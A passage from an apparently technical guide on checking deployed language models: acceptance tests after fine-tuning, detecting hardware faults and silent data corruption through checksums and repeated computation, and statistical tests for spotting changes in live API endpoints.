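An operator can also quantize the original weights and keep the LoRA matrices in 16 bits. This preserves the learned update exactly, but adds it to weights that may differ from the ones it was trained with. In both cases, the operator should test the final combination, because it may be unsafe even if the fine-tuned model and the quantized original each pass their tests.

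### An acceptance procedure

Before training, the operator writes down the smallest gain on the target task that would justify the change and the largest acceptable loss on everything else. Setting these limits afterwards makes it too easy to excuse a bad result. As in the quantization test, the original and fine-tuned models should run in otherwise identical configurations.

The operator tests the model on the target task with examples that were not in the training data. If several saved copies reach the required gain, the earliest is usually the best candidate, given what Schreiber and Goldstein found about late training.

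The operator measures KL at each position and counts flips on unrelated prompts, as for a quantized copy. The KL limit from the quantization test does not apply here, because it relates divergence to lost accuracy for rounding errors only. It is better to compare the new model with a control that the operator trains on the same prompts with answers known to be good. If the new model's outputs on unrelated text have changed much more than the control's, its training answers are the likely cause. Ability tests should include open-ended instructions as well as multiple-choice questions. Domingues and colleagues treat a rise in misbehaviour as suspect when ability has also fallen by more than five points, and an operator could use the same figure to decide when to read the answers by hand.

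The operator next runs the original safety tests, including harmful requests that the model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. The operator compares the results request by request and reports each kind of misbehaviour separately, along with the share of incoherent answers. The operator then repeats the tests with prompts that resemble the training data. Each prompt needs many sampled answers. At the 0.41 percent rate that Dubiński and colleagues measured after repair, a sample of 100 answers would contain no misaligned ones about two-thirds of the time, while a sample of 800 would contain none only 4 percent of the time.

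If any result goes beyond its limit, the operator rejects the model or repeats the full validation, as for a new model. A retrained model needs its own tests even when the data and settings are the same, because results differ between random seeds and a faulty chip can corrupt a training run.

Teams should compare each later update with the last fully validated model as well as with the previous version. Ten updates might each pass with a KL divergence of 0.005 nats from the version before. Because KL grows with the square of a small change, ten equal steps in the same direction would put the model roughly 0.5 nats from the validated one.

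## Finding hardware faults that corrupt outputs

A quantized or fine-tuned model can pass all its acceptance tests and still give users wrong answers, because the machine running it may make calculation errors. A hardware fault usually affects a single chip, sometimes only for an instant, so the operator has to test the machines as well as the model.

### Soft errors, permanent faults and intermittent faults

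A soft error, such as a bit flipped by a high-energy particle or a fluctuation in voltage, happens once, so repeating the computation gives the right result. A permanent fault is physical damage. For example, a wire stuck at 0 gives a wrong value whenever it should carry a 1, and repeating the computation on the same chip repeats the mistake. An intermittent fault is also lasting damage, but it causes errors only under certain conditions, such as high temperature, low voltage or a particular pattern of data.

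Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, trace lasting damage to defects that escape the manufacturer's tests, weak structures that fail early in use, and wear. Wear causes errors by making transistors slow. A transistor switches on when the voltage at its gate exceeds a threshold, and years of electrical stress create tiny defects that raise this threshold. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026) give the switching delay as roughly

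$$\text{delay} \propto \frac{1}{\mu\,(V_{dd}-V_{th})}$$

where $V_{dd}$ is the supply voltage, $V_{th}$ the threshold voltage and $\mu$ a measure of how easily charge moves through the transistor. Ageing raises $V_{th}$ and lowers $\mu$, and both changes lengthen the delay.

A chip's clock gives every chain of logic gates a fixed time to finish. When the time is up, the chip stores whatever value is at the end of the chain, even if the calculation is still under way. Designers therefore allow more time than the slowest chain needs, but transistors slow down as their threshold voltage rises with age. Sarmadi and colleagues put this rise at about 50 millivolts over ten years. Suppose the threshold starts at 0.30 volts and delay is inversely proportional to $V_{dd}-V_{th}$, the supply voltage minus the threshold. With a supply of 0.80 volts, the difference falls from 0.50 to 0.45 volts and the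 delay grows by 11 percent. With a supply of 0.60 volts, it falls from 0.30 to 0.25 volts and the delay grows by 20 percent. A margin of 15 percent would be enough at the higher voltage but not at the lower one. A worn chip may therefore make mistakes only when it lowers its voltage to save power, and only on data that uses its slowest chains.

### Why the position of the bit matters

An FP16 number has one sign bit $s$, five exponent bits that form a whole number $E$, and ten fraction bits that form a whole number $F$. Except at the ends of the exponent's range, its value is

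$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-15} \times \left(1+\frac{F}{1024}\right)$$

For 0.5, $E$ is 14 (01110 in binary) and $F$ is 0. The table shows what single flips do to this number.

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Exponent, highest bit | 32,768 |
| Exponent, second bit | 0.00195 |
| Exponent, third bit | 0.03125 |
| Exponent, fourth bit | 0.125 |
| Exponent, lowest bit | 1 |
| Fraction, highest bit | 0.75 |
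| Fraction, lowest bit | 0.5005 |

Only flipping the highest exponent bit can produce a number large enough to dominate a sum. In any number smaller than 2 this bit is 0, and flipping it raises $E$ by 16, which multiplies the number by 65,536. But a number between 1 and 2 becomes infinity or NaN ("not a number"). In numbers of 2 or more the bit is already 1, and flipping it shrinks them almost to zero.

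Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped chosen bits while a small Phi model answered yes-or-no questions. Flipping the highest exponent bit lowered accuracy to 62.8 percent, while flipping a bit in any other position left it above 80 percent. They rank number formats by how well a model recovers from a random flip, with quantized integers first, then FP16, 32-bit floating point and BF16. An integer has no exponent, so flipping the highest bit of an 8-bit integer changes it by only 128 quantization steps. BF16 has eight exponent bits, and the worst flip multiplies a number by $2^{128}$. The 32-bit format also has eight exponent bits, but a random flip is half as likely to hit the highest one, which probably explains why it ranks above BF16.

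### No effect, a wrong output or a crash

A flipped bit can have no effect on the output, change the output without warning, or crash the program. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often each happens. They ran six models, with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights, 4,000 times each on an A100 GPU. In each run, they injected one to eight faults by flipping bits in the registers that individual GPU instructions use. They counted any change in the generated tokens as a wrong output, even if the new text meant the same thing.

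On average, 21.7 percent of runs were abnormal with one fault and 85.6 percent with eight. The increase is what one would expect if each fault acted alone, since eight independent chances of 21.7 percent give

$$1-(1-0.217)^8 \approx 0.86$$

Crashes increased much faster than wrong outputs, probably because a crash ends a run before it can finish with a wrong output.

Most crashes came from corrupted memory addresses and similar errors. A GPU uses whole-number arithmetic to work out where its data is stored, and if a flipped bit produces an address outside the permitted range, the GPU stops the program. A wrong number in floating-point arithmetic usually triggers no error. Chai and colleagues traced 89 percent of 200 silent errors to wrong numbers and 11 percent to addresses that were wrong but still permitted. In one case, a single flip turned about 0.2 into $6.8 \times 10^{37}$. Flipping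 the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit register caused silent errors in up to 24 percent of runs, while flipping low-order bits caused them in less than 1 percent. But low-order flips crashed about 17 percent of runs, because a register may hold an address instead of a number.

An operator who sees unexplained GPU crashes should therefore test the machine for silent errors too, since the same fault can cause both.

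### Effects on accuracy

Huang, Di and Li asked how often a flipped bit makes an answer wrong. Their tool, LLMFI, flips one bit per run, either in a number a layer has just computed or in a stored weight. They tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B on 13 tasks in FP16 with greedy decoding, and repeated each test item ten times with a randomly placed fault each time. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by up to 4.25 points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on tasks where the model writes out an answer. The table shows rounded averages, in percent, for the two tasks with the largest losses, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and HumanEval (short programs).

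| When the fault occurs | BoolQ, computed number | BoolQ, weight | HumanEval, computed number | HumanEval, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 83.71 | 83.71 | 42.43 | 42.43 |
| Reading the prompt | 82.81 | 82.05 | 40.18 | 38.23 |
| First token | 79.47 | 83.12 | 38.48 | 37.43 |
| A later token | 83.71 | 83.71 | 41.99 | 41.85 |

On BoolQ, the first token is the answer, so a later fault cannot change it. In a longer answer, the first token affects everything that follows, but Huang and colleagues found that a few later tokens can also be critical. When they injected faults at every fourth step of one mathematics problem, faults at most steps did not affect accuracy, but faults at two steps reduced it by up to 10 percent. They suggest that the rest of the reasoning depends on the tokens at those two steps, which may be numbers used in a calculation, for example.

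Corrupted weights do more damage in long answers because the model reuses them. A wrong weight affects every later token until the server reloads the model, whereas a wrong intermediate number affects one pass through the model, and later steps usually proceed normally if the chosen token stays the same. On HumanEval, a fault that occurs while the model reads the prompt lowers the score by 4.2 points if it hits a weight and by 2.3 points if it hits an intermediate number. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are less sensitive to corrupted weights because many of the damaged ones are never used. Bit flips in the key-value cache lowered accuracy on the science questions by less than one point on average, but flips in one layer of Phi lowered it to 73.3 percent.

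The effect of a fault depends partly on which block it hits, because later blocks can correct an error. Each block adds its result to a running total, and normalization rescales that total, so a moderate error early on may fade. An error in the last blocks is followed by little computation that could reduce it. On the science questions, Phi's accuracy was between 81.3 and 82.2 percent for faults in any of the first 29 blocks and about 80.3 percent for faults in the last three. Huang and colleagues also compared parts of the last block and found that the most sensitive was the down-projection matrix, which shrinks the long list of intermediate numbers back to its normal length. They think that shrinking the list concentrates the error. The matrix is also one of the final operations before the output, which may explain part of the effect.

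Chai and colleagues found a different pattern across layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, the first block was the most vulnerable, with an error rate near 30 percent. They tested different models and counted any changed token as an error, while Huang and colleagues counted wrong answers. The two studies agree more closely about the end of the network, where Chai and colleagues found the output head to be the most vulnerable component in every model. Because the first block can also be vulnerable, an operator cannot assume that protecting the last few blocks is enough.

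When many bits flip, the output may reveal the fault. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped bits throughout the weights of models with up to eight billion weights. The faulty answers were mostly fluent text with bad reasoning at low error rates, and mostly malformed or repeated tokens at high rates. In programming tasks, the change was abrupt, at about one flipped bit per billion. That is about 128 flips among the 128 billion bits of an eight-billion-weight model in a 16-bit format, and about eight of them would hit the highest exponent bit of a weight. When only a few bits flip, a reader is unlikely to suspect the hardware, because language models also make reasoning mistakes on working hardware.

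### From injected faults to real failure rates

Fault-injection experiments estimate the probability of a wrong answer after a fault. The operator also needs to know how often faults happen, which these experiments don't measure because the researchers choose how many to inject. If one flipped bit in every request lowers accuracy by 5 points, one flipped bit in one of every million requests lowers it by 0.000005 points.

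Injected faults may also differ from real ones in type and frequency. Many of these experiments flip single bits, which memory hardware often corrects. Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and found that one defect can corrupt a small patch or a whole row of a matrix. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) say that their injection rates exceed those reported for large training systems, and call their experiments stress tests.

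*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two field reports on accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta used about 16,000 H100 GPUs, which gives a rate of one event per 144,000 GPU-days, or about 400 GPU-years. At that rate, a server with eight GPUs would have one event in about 50 years, and a fleet of 1,000 GPUs would have one every five months. Google's estimate cannot be converted this way without the number of chips.

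Meta's figure is probably an underestimate, because it includes only corruption that interrupted the job and that engineers then traced to its cause. It also comes from training, which may stress hardware differently from answering requests. And the average doesn't show how unevenly errors are spread across GPUs. Most GPUs may never produce one, while a defective GPU may produce thousands in an hour.

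Ma and colleagues cite studies of ordinary processors (CPUs) by Dixit and colleagues at Meta, Hochschild and colleagues at Google, and Wang and colleagues, who examined a large population of production CPUs. These studies associate silent corruption with defects in individual devices that cause errors at certain temperatures or levels of use. Real accelerator faults also depend on conditions like these, but the share of CPUs that are defective is not a reliable estimate of the share for GPUs, which have a different design and workload.

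Wen and colleagues list typical rates of $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-11}$ errors per bit for data-centre memory with error correction, citing a 2009 field study, and $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-8}$ for on-chip memory. They give no time period for these rates, so an operator cannot convert them into errors per day.

### Training on faulty machines

A hardware fault during training can corrupt the weights. Every machine that loads the weight file then gets the same corrupted weights, and comparing file hashes across machines won't reveal the problem because the hashes all match.

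Ma and colleagues studied silent data corruption on 15 accelerator servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn from production because of it. They paired each with a healthy server, gave both the same training job, and made all the software deterministic. Healthy servers always returned identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from the fault.

When Ma and colleagues checked the output of every attention and feed-forward layer, three of the 15 servers made no errors. On the worst server, about 2.9 percent of the numbers from the attention layers were wrong. Errors often came in bursts, with long periods of correct results between them. Some wrong numbers differed from the right ones by a factor of more than a hundred, but their effect on each training step was small. In the worst case, the error in the gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights) was 5.1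 percent of the gradient's size.

When Ma and colleagues trained a model from scratch on each server, the training loss was nearly the same on faulty and healthy machines, but the weights drifted apart. They drifted at similar speeds on most of the faulty servers, whether errors were frequent or rare. A small error can put training on a slightly different path, and later steps increase the distance. Their fine-tuning experiments with Mistral 7B show that a different path does not necessarily lead to a worse model. The table gives the percentage test accuracy on three sets of questions and, in brackets, the percentage of predictions that differ from those of the model trained on a healthy server.

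| Training | CosmosQA | MathQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.33 (44.80) | 24.02 (82.35) | 74.70 (29.30) |
| Healthy server | 90.79 | 37.22 | 83.80 |
| Healthy server, different data order | 89.50 (6.70) | 38.83 (56.75) | 86.30 (18.70) |
| Faulty server 11 | 90.61 (4.54) | 36.82 (38.53) | 87.10 (15.60) |
| Faulty server 6 | 0.00 (100.00) | 36.92 (36.82) | 84.70 (16.30) |

Server 11 made errors most often, but its models were about as accurate as the healthy server's, and changing the data order would have altered their predictions more than the faults did. Server 6 also produced normal models for two of the tasks, but its CosmosQA model got every question wrong because the training loss had jumped near the end of the run, too late for further training to repair the weights. One successful fine-tuning run therefore doesn't prove that a server is healthy.

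Tyagi and colleagues studied many more faults in smaller models. They collected over 6,000 error patterns from their simulated H100 defects and reproduced them in 7,664 complete training runs of GPT-2 models, each with one faulty GPU among 16. Depending on the model and number format, 57 to 76 percent of runs ended with normal perplexity, defined as within 1 percent of the fault-free value. The table shows results for the smaller model, which has 124 million weights. The "normal" column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

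| Number format | Normal | Changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Faults in up to 1 percent of training steps did not measurably worsen perplexity. Perplexity worsened when faults affected at least 5 percent of steps, and it worsened more when they began early in training. Some models with normal perplexity still scored lower on tests of reading and reasoning, so perplexity alone cannot show that a model trained on a suspect machine is undamaged.

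Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format during training, followed by BF16 and FP16, while Huang and colleagues found FP16 more resilient than BF16 when a trained model answers questions. The training ranking is based on how much perplexity varied among the runs that finished, so it excludes crashes, which were most frequent with FP8. Training software checks the loss for infinity and NaN and skips the update if it finds either. A bit flip in BF16 can produce an enormous number, which is more likely to trigger this check, while a flip in FP16 more often produces a wrong number that passes. An inference server may have no such check, which would explain why BF16 does worse there.

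An operator who fine-tunes a model can repeat part of the training on another machine with deterministic software and compare the weights bit for bit. Repeating all of a small LoRA run may be practical. If the two results differ, at least one machine has made an error, and a third run will usually show which.

### Error-correcting memory and checksums

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word of data. To correct any single flipped bit, the extra bits must be able to indicate which bit it was, or that there was none. With $n$ data bits and $r$ extra bits, this requires

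$$2^r \ge n+r+1$$

For 64 data bits, $r$ must be at least 7, and an eighth check bit lets the memory detect two flips without correcting them. These eight bits increase storage by 12.5 percent. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao note that such codes can miss three or more flips in a word. The codes also cannot detect errors that happen on unprotected connections or during computation, so if a worn circuit produces a wrong sum, the memory stores it without detecting an error.

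Checksums on matrix products cover some of these errors. Let $A$ be the inputs to a layer, with one row per token, $W$ its weights and $Y = AW$ its outputs. If $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, then $\mathbf{1}^{\top}A$ is the sum of the rows of $A$, and a correct calculation satisfies

$$(\mathbf{1}^{\top}A)\,W = \mathbf{1}^{\top}Y$$

For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\11&4\end{pmatrix}$$

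Adding the rows of $A$ gives (4, 6), and multiplying this by $W$ gives (16, 6), which matches the column sums of $Y$. If a fault changes the 11 in $Y$ to 13, the first column sums to 18 instead of 16. Rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the software has to tolerate small differences and can miss small errors.

The extra multiplication takes $1/m$ as much arithmetic as the original product when the layer processes $m$ tokens together. This adds 0.1 percent for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but it doubles the arithmetic when the server generates one token for a single user. It also adds memory access, and memory access already limits the speed of most language models.

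Huang and colleagues therefore propose protecting only the matrix products whose outputs are no longer than their inputs, such as the one involving the sensitive shrinking matrix. In their tests, this protected 31 to 32 percent of the matrix arithmetic operations and prevented 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy loss from injected faults. They did not measure the effect on running time.

This form of checksum misses a weight that is already wrong in memory, because both sides of the equation use the wrong weight and still agree. The operator can detect this error by calculating $W\mathbf{1}$ when the model is loaded and later checking that $A(W\mathbf{1})$ equals $Y\mathbf{1}$, or by periodically comparing a hash of the weights in GPU memory with the original hash.

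Checksums did much worse on real faults than on injected ones. Ma and colleagues tried them on their faulty servers and could not detect errors reliably. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao suggest that the faults were outside the matrix multiplication units, where these checksums would not find them. Coverage in injection experiments may therefore be high because researchers put the faults where checksums could find them. Ma and colleagues conclude that repeating computations may be the best way to detect real faults.

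### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, a machine performs a computation whose correct result the operator already has. The cloud provider that supplied Ma and colleagues with servers uses a short training run as its known-answer test. It runs this test, along with stress tests of the chips and their connections, when it installs a server and again when a customer returns one. A server can start to fail between tests, and some of the 15 servers passed before a training job and failed afterwards.

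An operator can test a machine that serves a language model by sending it fixed prompts and comparing the full logits with a stored result from healthy machines of the same type. With deterministic software and an identical configuration, every bit should match. In the default mode, results can vary between runs, and allowing for that variation can hide small errors. But a deterministic mode uses different kernels, so it may not exercise the faulty part of the chip in the same way. Running the test in both modes is safer. A mismatch can also come from a compiler or configuration error, so the operator should confirm the configuration before concluding that the chip is faulty.

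Known-answer tests can miss intermittent faults. If a machine makes an error in 1 percent of test runs, the operator needs about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. At 0.1 percent, the operator needs about 3,000. These numbers assume that the test reproduces the conditions that cause errors. On one of Ma and colleagues' servers, errors were rare when the researchers paused to compare results after every layer, but appeared at every step when they compared only once per step. They attribute the difference to the pauses, which lowered the load on the chips. The test should therefore use batches of realistic size and keep the GPU as busy and as hot as normal traffic does.

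The main drawback of testing is lost serving time. Five minutes per machine per day takes 0.35 percent of its capacity. Operators can run the test when traffic is low, as long as the test itself puts the machine under load.

### Repeated computation

Running every request twice would double the computation, so Huang and colleagues repeat only the first output token. After the model has processed the prompt and produced this token, it computes the token again from the stored keys and values, and the server starts over if the two results differ. This detected 82.2 percent of the injected computation faults that caused wrong answers, and increased the waiting time for the first token by 3.4 percent. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the stored keys and values, which both computations used. A corrupted weight or a permanent fault could also affect both computations in the same way. The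 method assumes greedy decoding, because randomly sampled tokens may differ even on a healthy machine. It can also raise false alarms when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, because the two computations may round differently.

To find lasting faults, the operator should repeat some requests on a different machine. Repeating 1 percent of traffic uses about 1 percent of capacity. If a faulty machine corrupts one request in 100, the operator will need about 10,000 requests on average to catch the first error, and will by then have sent out about 100 corrupted answers. If the machine corrupts one request in 1,000, detection takes ten times as long, but the expected number of corrupted answers is still about 100, because it depends only on the share of traffic repeated. When two machines' outputs differ, a third machine can usually show which is wrong. A customer who can only query the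 endpoint cannot run these checks, and their requests may not reach the faulty machine.

Developers can use the same idea during training. Ma and colleagues suggest adding one spare copy of the model that repeats the work of a different training copy at each step. With 64 training copies, this adds about 1.6 percent to the hardware and checks each copy once every 64 steps.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao instead repeat a training step only when their software detects a sudden jump in the gradient or in the size of the weight updates. They tested this on models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. For the smallest model, injected faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and recomputation brought it back to 3.50. Detection slowed training by about 1 percent. However, the researchers switched off the faults during the repeated step. On a chip with a permanent fault, the repeated step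 could be wrong in the same way, so it should run on another machine. The method is also designed to ignore errors that cause no jump, including those that slowly make the weights diverge from those of a fault-free run.

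## Choosing a statistical test for a live endpoint

A customer who cannot hash an endpoint's weight files or run known-answer tests on its machines can still check for changes by sending the same prompts at two different times and comparing the responses. Responses vary even when nobody changes anything, so the customer needs a statistical test of whether both sets come from the same output distribution. The choice of test depends mainly on whether the endpoint returns logprobs or only text.

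### The question as a two-sample test

Let $P$ be the endpoint's output distribution when the operator recorded the baseline, and $Q$ its distribution now. The operator has a sample of responses from each. A two-sample test computes a number from the two samples, the test statistic, which tends to be larger when $P$ and $Q$ differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if $P = Q$. The operator chooses a level $\alpha$, such as 5 percent, and reports a change when the p-value falls below it. If the endpoint hasn't changed, the probability of a false alarm is $\alpha$. The test's power is the probability that the operator reports a change when there is one.

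Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that the baseline sample can come from two places. Earlier responses from the same endpoint show whether it has changed. Responses from the reference model, run on the operator's own machines, show whether the endpoint serves the model that passed validation. Earlier responses are easier to get, but comparing against them won't reveal quantization if the provider was already serving a quantized copy when they were collected.

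### Logprob tracking

When an endpoint returns logprobs, Chauvin and colleagues need only a one-letter prompt and one token of output. Their test has five steps:

1. Send the prompt "x" $N$ times for the baseline and $N$ times now, and record the top-k logprobs for the first output token.
2. List every token that appears in any of the $2N$ responses, and fill in missing logprobs with the lowest value in the same response.
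3. For each token $i$, compute its average logprob in the baseline, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$, and now, $\bar a_i^{(2)}$.
4. Average the absolute differences over all $n$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

5. Pool the $2N$ responses, split them at random into two groups of $N$, and compute $S$ again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an $S$ at least as large as the real one.

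The last step is a permutation test. If nothing has changed, the labels "baseline" and "now" are arbitrary, so the real split should look like a random one.

Suppose we compare two tokens across three baseline responses and three current ones. Token A has logprobs of −0.70, −0.72 and −0.71 in the baseline and −0.75, −0.77 and −0.76 now, so its average has moved by 0.05. Token B has gone from −1.20, −1.18 and −1.19 to −1.12, −1.10 and −1.11, so its average has moved by 0.08. The statistic is the average of these two changes, 0.065. There are 20 ways to split six responses into two groups of three, and only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give a value this large, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Three responses per side can never give a lower p-value, even when the two sets of readings don't overlap, as here. With ten per side, there are 184,756 splits and the p-value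 can be as low as about 0.00001.

The permutation test allows any shape of logprob distribution, but it assumes that the baseline and new responses are interchangeable if the model hasn't changed. If the baseline comes from a quiet night and the new sample from a busy afternoon, run-to-run variation alone can produce a low p-value.

Longer prompts help very little. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, and the longest did only about 1 percent better than the single-letter prompt.

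### Model Equality Testing

With text alone, the operator has to compare samples of whole answers. Counting identical answers doesn't work well, because two samples of ten long answers may contain no duplicates even when they come from the same model. Gao and colleagues instead measure how similar the answers are. Their similarity measure, or kernel, counts the positions at which two answers of up to $L$ tokens have the same token:

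$$k(y,z) = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i = z_i\}$$

The test statistic estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarity within each sample with similarity between the samples:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are independent answers from $P$, and $z$ and $z'$ are independent answers from $Q$, all to the same prompt. The operator averages the result over prompts.

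Suppose the baseline answers are "red car", "red car" and "red bus", and the new answers are "red bus", "blue bus" and "blue bus". Pairs within each sample match at 4/3 word positions on average, while pairs across the samples match at 2/3. The estimate is 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. If both samples came from the same model, it would be close to zero on average. The operator then finds a p-value by permutation, or by drawing many pairs of samples from the reference model to see how large the estimate gets by chance.

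With this kernel, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences in token probability over positions and tokens. Squaring makes small changes hard to detect, since a shift of 0.01 in one probability adds only 0.0001. However, the method works for prompts without an answer key.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues prompted models with 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages and sampled an average of ten continuations per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. At the 5 percent level, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantized and watermarked copies of five models. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in the text to recognize it later.) Power was lower when they compared characters instead of tokens, and many commercial endpoints return only decoded text.

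Counting matches by position also makes the test sensitive to formatting. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, and the test reported a difference in every trial. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. With the space restored, the test reported a difference in only 21 percent of trials.

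### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues propose a different test for operators who can run the reference model themselves. It asks how typical each of the endpoint's answers would be for the reference model:

1. Send each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the endpoint once, and to the reference model 100 times with the same settings.
2. Score every answer by its average log-rank under the reference model. A token's rank is 1 if the reference model considers it the most probable next token, 2 if it is the second most probable, and so on.
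3. For each prompt, find the percentile of the endpoint's score among the 100 reference scores, breaking ties at random.
4. Test whether the 100 percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

An answer whose tokens have ranks 1, 1, 2, 1 and 10 gets a score of (0 + 0 + 0.69 + 0 + 2.30)/5, or about 0.60. If that score exceeds 64 of the 100 reference scores, its percentile is 0.64. When the endpoint serves the reference model, every percentile is equally likely. If it serves a copy that chooses improbable tokens more often, the percentiles tend to be closer to 1.

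For the last step, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises statistic. If $n$ percentiles were spread perfectly evenly, the $k$-th smallest would be $(k-\tfrac12)/n$. The statistic adds up the squared distances of the actual percentiles, $u_1 \le \dots \le u_n$, from these positions, plus a small constant:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(u_k - \frac{k-\tfrac12}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Four evenly spaced percentiles (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give the minimum of 0.021, while 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.383.

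The test sends the endpoint one ordinary question at a time, so a dishonest provider would struggle to recognize these requests and route them to the genuine model. But the operator has to generate 10,000 reference answers and needs the model's weights, so the test can't be used on closed models.

The false-alarm rate also needs checking in practice. Zhu and colleagues ran the same three models on two types of GPU and tested for a difference between the GPU types at the 5 percent level. Their test reported a difference in 5.8 to 9.4 percent of trials, and their version of Gao and colleagues' test did so in 8.4 to 14.2 percent. A small real difference between the GPUs may explain the excess, but an operator who expected a 5 percent alarm rate would get up to nearly three times as many alarms.

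### Border inputs

The cheapest text-only method uses what Chauvin and colleagues, in their later paper, call border inputs, which are prompts whose two most probable first tokens are nearly tied. At a temperature near zero, the model always returns the same first token for an ordinary prompt, but for a border input it sometimes returns one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. A slight change in the logits breaks the tie, and the model then returns only one of them.

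Their main theoretical result explains why a low temperature helps. Suppose a small change to the model shifts the logit of token $i$ by $\delta_i$. In terms of these shifts, the signal-to-noise ratio of one response is given by

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta)}{T^2}$$

where the variance weights each token by its probability at temperature $T$. After $n$ responses, even the best possible test at level $\alpha$ misses the change with a probability of about

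$$\Phi\left(z_\alpha - \sqrt{n}\;\mathrm{SNR}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a level of 5 percent.

If only two tokens have non-negligible probability, $p$ and $1-p$, and the gap between their logits changes by $d$, the squared ratio is $d^2\,p(1-p)/T^2$. The table shows $p(1-p)/T^2$.

| Temperature | Exact tie | Gap of 0.5 between the logits |
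|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | practically 0 |

When two tokens are tied, $p(1-p)$ stays at 0.25 as the temperature $T$ falls, while $1/T^2$ grows without limit. If there is any fixed gap between them, the leading token's probability approaches 1 exponentially fast and the signal vanishes. When a tied pair's gap changes by 0.01, a test needs about 25 responses at a temperature of 0.01 to reach roughly 80 percent power, and about 250,000 at a temperature of 1.

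Exact ties should be extremely rare, since logits can take any value. But Chauvin and colleagues found many, which they attribute to rounding and run-to-run variation. For instance, BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a server that stores logits in BF16 often rounds nearby ones to the same value. At a temperature of exactly zero, only run-to-run variation can make a border input return different tokens, so a fully deterministic server would appear to have no border inputs at that setting.

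To find border inputs, the operator sends thousands of one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that return more than one first token. If two first tokens are equally likely and no others are possible, three samples will include both 75 percent of the time. The operator then samples each border input 50 times to set a baseline.

In its simplest form, the later check reports a change if either sample contains a token that the other lacks. This rule needs more than a handful of new responses. If the model is unchanged and two tokens are evenly tied, three draws have a 25 percent chance of all returning the same token, which would cause a false alarm. With ten draws, the chance falls to 0.2 percent. Chauvin and colleagues took three draws from each of five border inputs and averaged the total variation distance from the baseline, which gives a number that the operator can compare with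 a threshold. Spreading 50 requests evenly over five prompts worked better than sending one prompt 50 times.

Border inputs are specific to one model, so the operator has to search for new ones after a real change. The baseline and the check must also use the same temperature. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many providers' endpoints behave differently at exactly zero than at temperatures just above it, though he has no firm explanation.

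### Repeated benchmarks and Stability Monitor

An operator can also run the same benchmark at regular intervals. This measures something users care about directly, but it takes many tokens. DailyBench, a public project by Jacob Phillips, tested five models four times a day on a shortened benchmark and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

In a smaller version, Chauvin and colleagues ask each of the 100 abstract algebra questions in MMLU several times, measure how much accuracy changes on each question, and average those changes. This is more sensitive than comparing total scores, for the same reason that counting flips is.

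Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe Stability Monitor, a system that uses the same prompts for every endpoint and so avoids the search for border inputs. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests and converts the first token of each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token. For each prompt, it compares the old vectors $X$ with the new vectors $Y$ through the energy distance

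$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

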